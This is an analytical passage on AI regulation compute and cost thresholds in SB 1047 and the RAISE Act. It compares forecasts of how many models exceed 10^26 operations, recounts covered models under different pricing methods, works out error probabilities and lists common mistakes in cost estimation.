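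The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most specific case that SB 1047 would reach startups. In a letter to Wiener that August, it called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups routinely exceeded it. As evidence, it said many startups, including some in its own portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But a company can spend that much on several models, experiments, data and staff without any single training run costing $100 million. Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, only six or seven had a model that cost at least that much to train by mid-2025, and none was a typical early-stage startup.

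The firm also warned that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, starting from three that it believed exceeded 3×10^25 operations: Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4. Epoch AI's list from the following year has 12 models at or above that size, so the number grew as fast as the firm expected. But SB 1047 applied the lower figure only to fine-tuned versions of models that were already covered, and no such model existed in August 2024. Only two of the 12, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the one for Opus 4 is speculative.

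The letter was right that the version it criticized set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but legislators added one later that month. Its broader concern about newer companies also has some support, since the first developer to pass the joint test was xAI, a relative newcomer. By then, though, xAI was training on one of the largest clusters in the world.

The debate over the RAISE Act followed the same pattern. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, Mowshowitz quotes Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, calling the act "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups," and replies that none of them would have to do anything. None of the four developers that pass the test at the baseline price is a small New York startup. Some opponents of SB 1047 made a different argument, which a count of covered companies cannot settle. According to Local News Matters, they expected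 the bill to have a chilling effect on small businesses that it did not regulate directly.

Mowshowitz also published a forecast by OpenAI's o3-pro model. It predicted about six American frontier developers by 2029: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and perhaps Amazon or Apple. Another six or so companies, beginning with Cohere, would qualify through distillation. Four of the first group had probably qualified by the end of 2026. Meta had enough computing power to join them, but no public estimate puts one of its models above 10^26 operations.

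### Forecasts of models above 10^26 operations

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted faster growth than the public evidence shows. Their figures can be compared directly with the yearly totals because, at the baseline price, whether a model passes the joint test depends only on the compute condition.

| | By the end of 2025 | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, median and 90 percent range | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) |
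| Epoch AI, median scenario | About 10 | About 30 |
| Models clearly or probably above 10^26 | 3 | At least 7 |
| The same, with the four borderline models of 2025 | 7 | At least 11 |

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the world's total AI computing. They assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023. They assigned 40 percent of the computing in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release.

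Kumar and Manning then divided that amount among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models in one size range together received roughly ten times as much compute as models a tenth as large, which implies similar numbers of models in each range. The largest run of the year took between 5 and 50 percent of all training compute. That share limits how many developers can train a model of that size, to at most two if it is 50 percent and at most 20 if it is 5 percent. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. When they applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the actual counts fell within its 90 percent ranges, though sometimes near the edge.

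Epoch AI instead started from the largest training run. It projected developers' investment in hardware, the computing each dollar would buy and the length of the run, which together implied that the computing used in the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year. It then used the historical spread of model sizes to estimate how many other models would come close to the largest. Its projection of 10 models "by 2026" appears to mean the start of that year, since it gives about 30 for the start of 2027. The 2027 estimate ranges from about 10 models in its conservative scenario to about 80 in its aggressive one.

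The 2025 count of three is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. It would match their median only if all four borderline models qualified, and even then it would be below Epoch AI's 10. The 2026 count is below Kumar and Manning's range and close to Epoch AI's conservative scenario.

A shortage of computing does not explain the whole gap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, about as fast as Kumar and Manning assumed for the world as a whole. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI put more computing into experiments and less into its flagship model's final training run.

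Chip capacity limited the largest training runs. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Using around half its chips for three months would have left too few for experiments and serving customers. He expected no new pretraining run of that size until 2027. Kumar and Manning projected a median of two models above 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, with a range of zero to five. If the LessWrong estimate for Mythos 5 is right, at least one arrived in 2026.

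The shortfall for 2026 is less certain than the one for 2025, because developers now disclose little. The 2026 total includes only one run for each of four companies, and leaves out OpenAI's models between GPT-5 and GPT-6 as well as any large run by Meta or a Chinese developer. Five more runs above the threshold would bring the total to the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, and it would take 17 more to reach their median.

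## Testing how far the count depends on the pricing method

A test that sets both a computing threshold and a cost threshold, as SB 1047's does, gives nearly the same count however an analyst prices computing. At least seven models released from 2023 to 2026 pass it at low, baseline and high cloud prices, and six or seven pass by amortized cost. The count varies much more under a test based on cost alone, which at least seven models pass by amortized cost, 13 at the baseline cloud price and 21 by development cost.

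### Recounting the models

The low and high prices below are mostly H100 rental prices from SemiAnalysis, converted to cost per operation at 40 percent utilization in BF16. For later models, the low price is instead the estimated cost per operation of Grok 4.

| Cloud price per 10^18 FLOP | Models of 2023 and 2024 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1.76 (low end of one-year contracts, early 2024) | $0.98 (Grok 4) |
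| Baseline | $4.00 | $1.20 |
| High | $4.65 (market index, late 2023) | $2.53 (market index, early 2025) |

For amortized cost, the recount uses Epoch AI's estimates where they exist. Where they don't, it uses Llama 3.1 405B's cost per operation ($1.32 per 10^18 FLOP) for models from 2023 or 2024 and Grok 4's for newer models.

The recount estimates development cost from Cottier and colleagues' median factor of 2.2 for experiments and their finding that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total. Together these give a development cost of 3.1 to 4.3 times the amortized cost of the final run, and the recount uses 3.7.

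| Method | Models, joint test | Developers, joint test | Models, dollar-only test | Developers, dollar-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | 6 or 7 | 3 or 4 | 7 or 8 | 3 or 4 |
| Low cloud price | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Baseline cloud price | 7 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| High cloud price | 7 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Development cost | 7 | 4 | 21 | 7 |

These counts are minimums because they assume only one new training run per company in 2026. They are stable mostly because eight models pass the dollar-only test at every cloud price: Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and the four flagship runs of 2026. All of these except Opus 4, which is borderline on compute, also pass the joint test.

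The models that change sides under the dollar-only test are smaller. The next table gives their costs in millions of dollars.

| Model | Low price | Baseline | High price | Amortized | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 88 | 200 | 232 | 30 | 111 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o | 67 | 152 | 177 | 50 | 185 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 144 | 167 | 47 | 175 |
| Grok-2 | 53 | 120 | 139 | 30 | 111 |
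| Doubao-pro | 44 | 100 | 116 | 33 | 122 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39 | 88 | 102 | 29 | 107 |
| GPT-4 | 37 | 84 | 98 | 40 | 148 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 37 | 84 | 98 | 28 | 102 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 51 | 62 | 131 | 51 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 60 | 126 | 49 | 181 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | 41 | 86 | 33 | 123 |

At the low price, no model from 2023 or 2024 meets the $100 million threshold. Gemini Ultra comes closest, but Google trained it on TPUs, so an H100 contract price is only a rough guide to what renting the chips would have cost. Llama 3.1 405B comes to $67 million, or $77 million using Meta's reported chip-hours.

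The high price adds four models to the baseline count: Doubao-pro, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth. GPT-4 stays just below the threshold, at $98 million.

Google is the uncertain case under amortized cost. Gemini Ultra's amortized cost works out to $0.60 per 10^18 operations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's to $0.50. At those rates, a Google model would need 1.7×10^26 to 2×10^26 operations to reach $100 million. Gemini 4 could therefore meet the compute condition without meeting the cost condition.

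With amortized cost, the first model also passes $100 million later. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the cost would have reached $100 million in about April 2024. The first model to pass was Grok-3, released ten months after that at a cost of roughly $450 million.

Pricing by development cost gives the highest count, but also the least reliable. Mistral Large 2, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok-2 and Gemini Ultra all exceed the threshold by about 11 percent or less, so a slightly lower multiplier would remove them. The method also assigns each model the cost of experiments that may have served several models. GPT-5 is a safer addition, since Epoch AI thinks its development used more computing than GPT-4.5's.

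Like the baseline count, the recount leaves out GLM-4-Plus.

Pricing hardly affects whether the largest developers meet a 12-month spending test like Michigan's, because they spend billions of dollars a year on computing. It matters more for MiniMax, whose $141 million of research computing would fall below the threshold if valued 30 percent lower.

### When the cost condition matters

The cost condition changes the result of a joint test only if 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million. On H100s at 40 percent utilization in BF16, they cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the rates in the cloud estimates for the largest models of 2023 and 2024, they would cost $360 million to $450 million, so the compute condition was much harder to meet for those models. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, they cost about $98 million, so the two conditions are nearly equivalent.

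The Grok 4 figure may be too low because it implies that each chip averaged 565 trillion operations per second. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, reports much lower measured speeds. An H100 reached 320 trillion operations per second in BF16 on one large mixture-of-experts model and 368 trillion in FP8 on another. At 368 trillion and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $151 million.

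The same measurements cast doubt on the idea that 8-bit training halves the cost. The paper gives speeds for one model in both formats on Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system, and the 8-bit version was only 22 percent faster. Training also requires moving data between chips and memory, and faster arithmetic does not eliminate all of that work.

The next table repeats the calculation for both formats and for newer chips. It uses $2.74 an hour for H100s, from the October 2026 index of completed rentals. For Blackwell chips, it uses $5.45 an hour, the November median for the newest generation of chips in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

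| Chip and format | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Break-even price | Cost in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16, 40% of peak | 396 | 70 million | $1.42 | $192 million |
| H100, FP8, 40% of peak | 792 | 35 million | $2.85 | $96 million |
| H100, BF16, measured | 320 | 87 million | $1.15 | $238 million |
| H100, FP8, measured | 368 | 75 million | $1.32 | $207 million |
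| GB200, BF16, measured | 857 | 32 million | $3.09 | $177 million |
| GB200, 8-bit, measured | 1,048 | 27 million | $3.77 | $144 million |
| GB300, 8-bit, measured | 1,233 | 23 million | $4.44 | $123 million |

Only one row falls below $100 million, and it assumes that H100s run at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak, while the measured speed was 19 percent. The measurements come from well-tuned tests on 256 to 1,024 chips. A run on tens of thousands of chips would probably lose more time to failures and communication, which would raise the cost, although better software could lower it.

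Blackwell prices are the weakest input. Sarı's median covers on-demand listings for an AMD chip and a consumer graphics card as well as Nvidia's data center chips. Digital Citizen reports a similar $5.50 to $5.80 for the B200, but the implied rent of $9.52 in late November would raise the cost of the 8-bit GB200 run to $252 million. In April 2026, when SemiAnalysis's B200 index was $3.68, the run would have cost about $98 million, so the cost condition came close to affecting the count that spring, before Blackwell rents rose.

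For recent TPUs, the result depends on whether training is priced at Google's own cost or at market rates. Google's TPU v6e performs about as well as an H100, so its break-even price at 40 percent utilization is also around $1.40 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis's public indexes cover three Nvidia chips and no TPUs, so they provide no comparable market price. By amortized cost, Google was already below break-even with its older chips, since 10^26 operations at Gemini Ultra's rate cost $60 million, but the legal tests use market prices.

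Cheaper computing could still make the cost condition harder to meet than the 10^26-operation condition. The AI Index reports that the price of hardware at a fixed performance level falls 30 percent a year. If rents fell at that rate from November 2026, the cost of 10^26 operations would drop from $144 million to $100 million by about the end of 2027 and to $68 million a year later. A model would then need about 1.5×10^26 operations to pass the joint test. Kumar and Manning project a median of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and the cost condition would exclude the smallest of those still to be trained. Rents rose during 2026, however, so the decline is not steady.

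### From error ranges to probabilities

A single cost estimate hides how likely a verdict is to be wrong. A log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, turns the 90 percent ranges from Cottier and colleagues (0.3 to 4 times the amortized estimate for GPUs, 0.2 to 5 times for TPUs) into rough probabilities:

σ = ln(upper multiple ÷ lower multiple) ÷ 3.29

chance of exceeding $100 million = Φ(ln(estimate ÷ $100 million) ÷ σ)

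Here σ is the width of the curve, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The middle 90 percent of that standard curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The formula gives σ = 0.79 for GPUs and 0.98 for TPUs. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate is half the threshold, so the result is Φ(−0.69 ÷ 0.79), or 19 percent.

For cloud estimates, the last column assumes a separate 90 percent error range of a factor of three for chip-hours and a factor of two for price, with independent errors. This also gives a σ of about 0.79.

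| Model | Amortized cost | Chance above $100 million | Cloud rental cost | Chance above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $490 million | 98% | $490 million | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $50 million | 19% | $170 million | 75% |
| GPT-4 | $40 million | 12% | $79 million | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $30 million | 11% | $192 million | 80% |
| Grok-2 | $30 million | 6% | $107 million | 53% |
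| Mistral Large | $10 million | Under 1% | $41 million | 13% |

Grok-2's "yes" under a dollar-only test is about as likely to be wrong as right, and GPT-4's "no" has more than a one in three chance of being wrong. The amortized count of zero for 2023 and 2024 is also uncertain. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the five earlier models in the table cost more than $100 million. The estimates share assumptions about hardware prices, so their errors are probably correlated to some extent, which would lower that chance.

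The calculation treats each published estimate as the median and gives every GPU model an error range of the same width. It also assumes that error ranges from a study of models up to 2023 still hold for Grok 4. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose chip-hours are public, hardware prices are the main source of error. Narrowing their error range to a factor of two lowers the chance that the model's amortized cost exceeded $100 million from 19 to 5 percent. Narrowing the range for rents to a factor of two raises the chance that its cloud cost exceeded $100 million from 75 to 90 percent.

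Changing from amortized cost to cloud rental cost raises Gemini Ultra's chance of meeting the $100 million threshold from 11 to 80 percent, even though the information about the run is the same. These probabilities don't show which method a law requires.

### Why estimates disagree

For most models, the largest source of disagreement is the amount of computing, followed by which costs to include, which price to use and the date of that price.

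| Source of disagreement | Typical size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | Factor of 3 to 5, and up to 30 for speculative estimates | GPT-4.5: 6.4×10^25 FLOP from benchmarks, 2.6×10^26 from hardware |
| Costs included | Factor of 3 to 4 | Llama 3.1 405B: $50 million amortized, $155 million to $215 million for development |
| Price chosen | Factor of about 2 | H100 in early 2024: $2.80 in a typical one-year contract, $5.78 in the market index |
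| Price date | 20 to 40 percent | H100 one-year contracts: up almost 40 percent from October 2025 to March 2026 |

The compute estimate matters even more under a joint test, because it affects both conditions. Only the developer can settle it.

A legislature can settle which costs to include by defining them. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a broad definition that covers experiments, discarded versions and the training of any larger model used for distillation. They cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of counting too narrowly, because its reported cost of under $6 million leaves out the reasoning model that DeepSeek used to help train it. The reported cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the whole project, but DeepSeek-V3 would meet a $100 million definition only if the omitted work cost more than $94 million.

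Definitions of "development cost" also differ. Cottier and colleagues include human labor, while Casper and colleagues exclude it, along with hardware purchases and work done only to reduce risks to society. If experiments doubled the computing for Llama 3.1 405B, its development cost without labor could still be $340 million at cloud prices, well above the $155 million to $215 million based on amortized cost.

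H100 rental prices still vary, even as the market has grown. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) cites a market median near $3.39 an hour. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives $5.97 an hour for prepaid blocks of H100 time on Amazon's cloud. The index of completed rentals was less than half of Amazon's price that month.

Casper and colleagues would also let a model qualify by meeting either the cost threshold or the compute threshold. A developer can trade one off against the other, since machine-generated data uses a lot of computing but is cheap, while data from human workers costs money and uses no computing. Under a joint test, a developer could avoid coverage by keeping a model below just one threshold. An either-or test would cover eight models by amortized cost, including Gemini 4, whatever Google's chips cost. But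 it would cover 17 at the high cloud price, so the count would again depend on price, which the joint test avoids.

### Common mistakes

Dividing a cost estimate by the number of operations exposes many errors. Cloud estimates should be roughly $3.60 to $4.50 per 10^18 operations for the largest models of 2023 and 2024, and about $1.00 to $1.40 for those of 2025. Amortized estimates for large models in both periods mostly fall between $0.50 and $1.90. An estimate far outside its range usually measures something else or uses the wrong price.

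| Mistake | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a cloud figure with an amortized one | Costs rise or fall much faster than compute | Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million seems to cost four times as much as GPT-4 at $40 million. By amortized cost alone, the difference is 25 percent. |
| Pricing an old run at current rents | The price is from after training began | An October 2026 price of $3.53 puts Llama 3.1 405B at $109 million. One-year contracts from the start of training give $77 million to $96 million. |
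| Applying one chip's price to another chip's hours | The cost per operation is far outside the usual range | GPT-4's estimated 53 million A100-hours cost $306 million at the early 2024 H100 index, or about $15 per 10^18 FLOP. |
| Assuming the wrong number format | Implied utilization is above about 60 percent | Completing 10^26 operations in 35 million H100-hours would take 80 percent of the chip's BF16 peak. |
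| Treating a company's budget as the cost of one model | The figure is in billions and comes without chip-hours | OpenAI's $3 billion training budget for 2024 is almost eight times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. |
| Confirming a cost with a compute estimate derived from it | The notes on the compute estimate cite a cost | Epoch AI worked out the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large from what they reportedly cost. |
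| Ignoring inflation adjustments | A model passes or fails by a few percent | The AI Index adjusts its figures for inflation, which could matter for Grok-2 at $107 million. |
| Multiplying the chances of meeting each condition | The joint chance is far below both | Claude Opus 4 has a 58 percent chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP and 61 percent of exceeding $100 million at the baseline price. The joint chance is 58 percent, not 35, because any run above 10^26 also passes on cost. |
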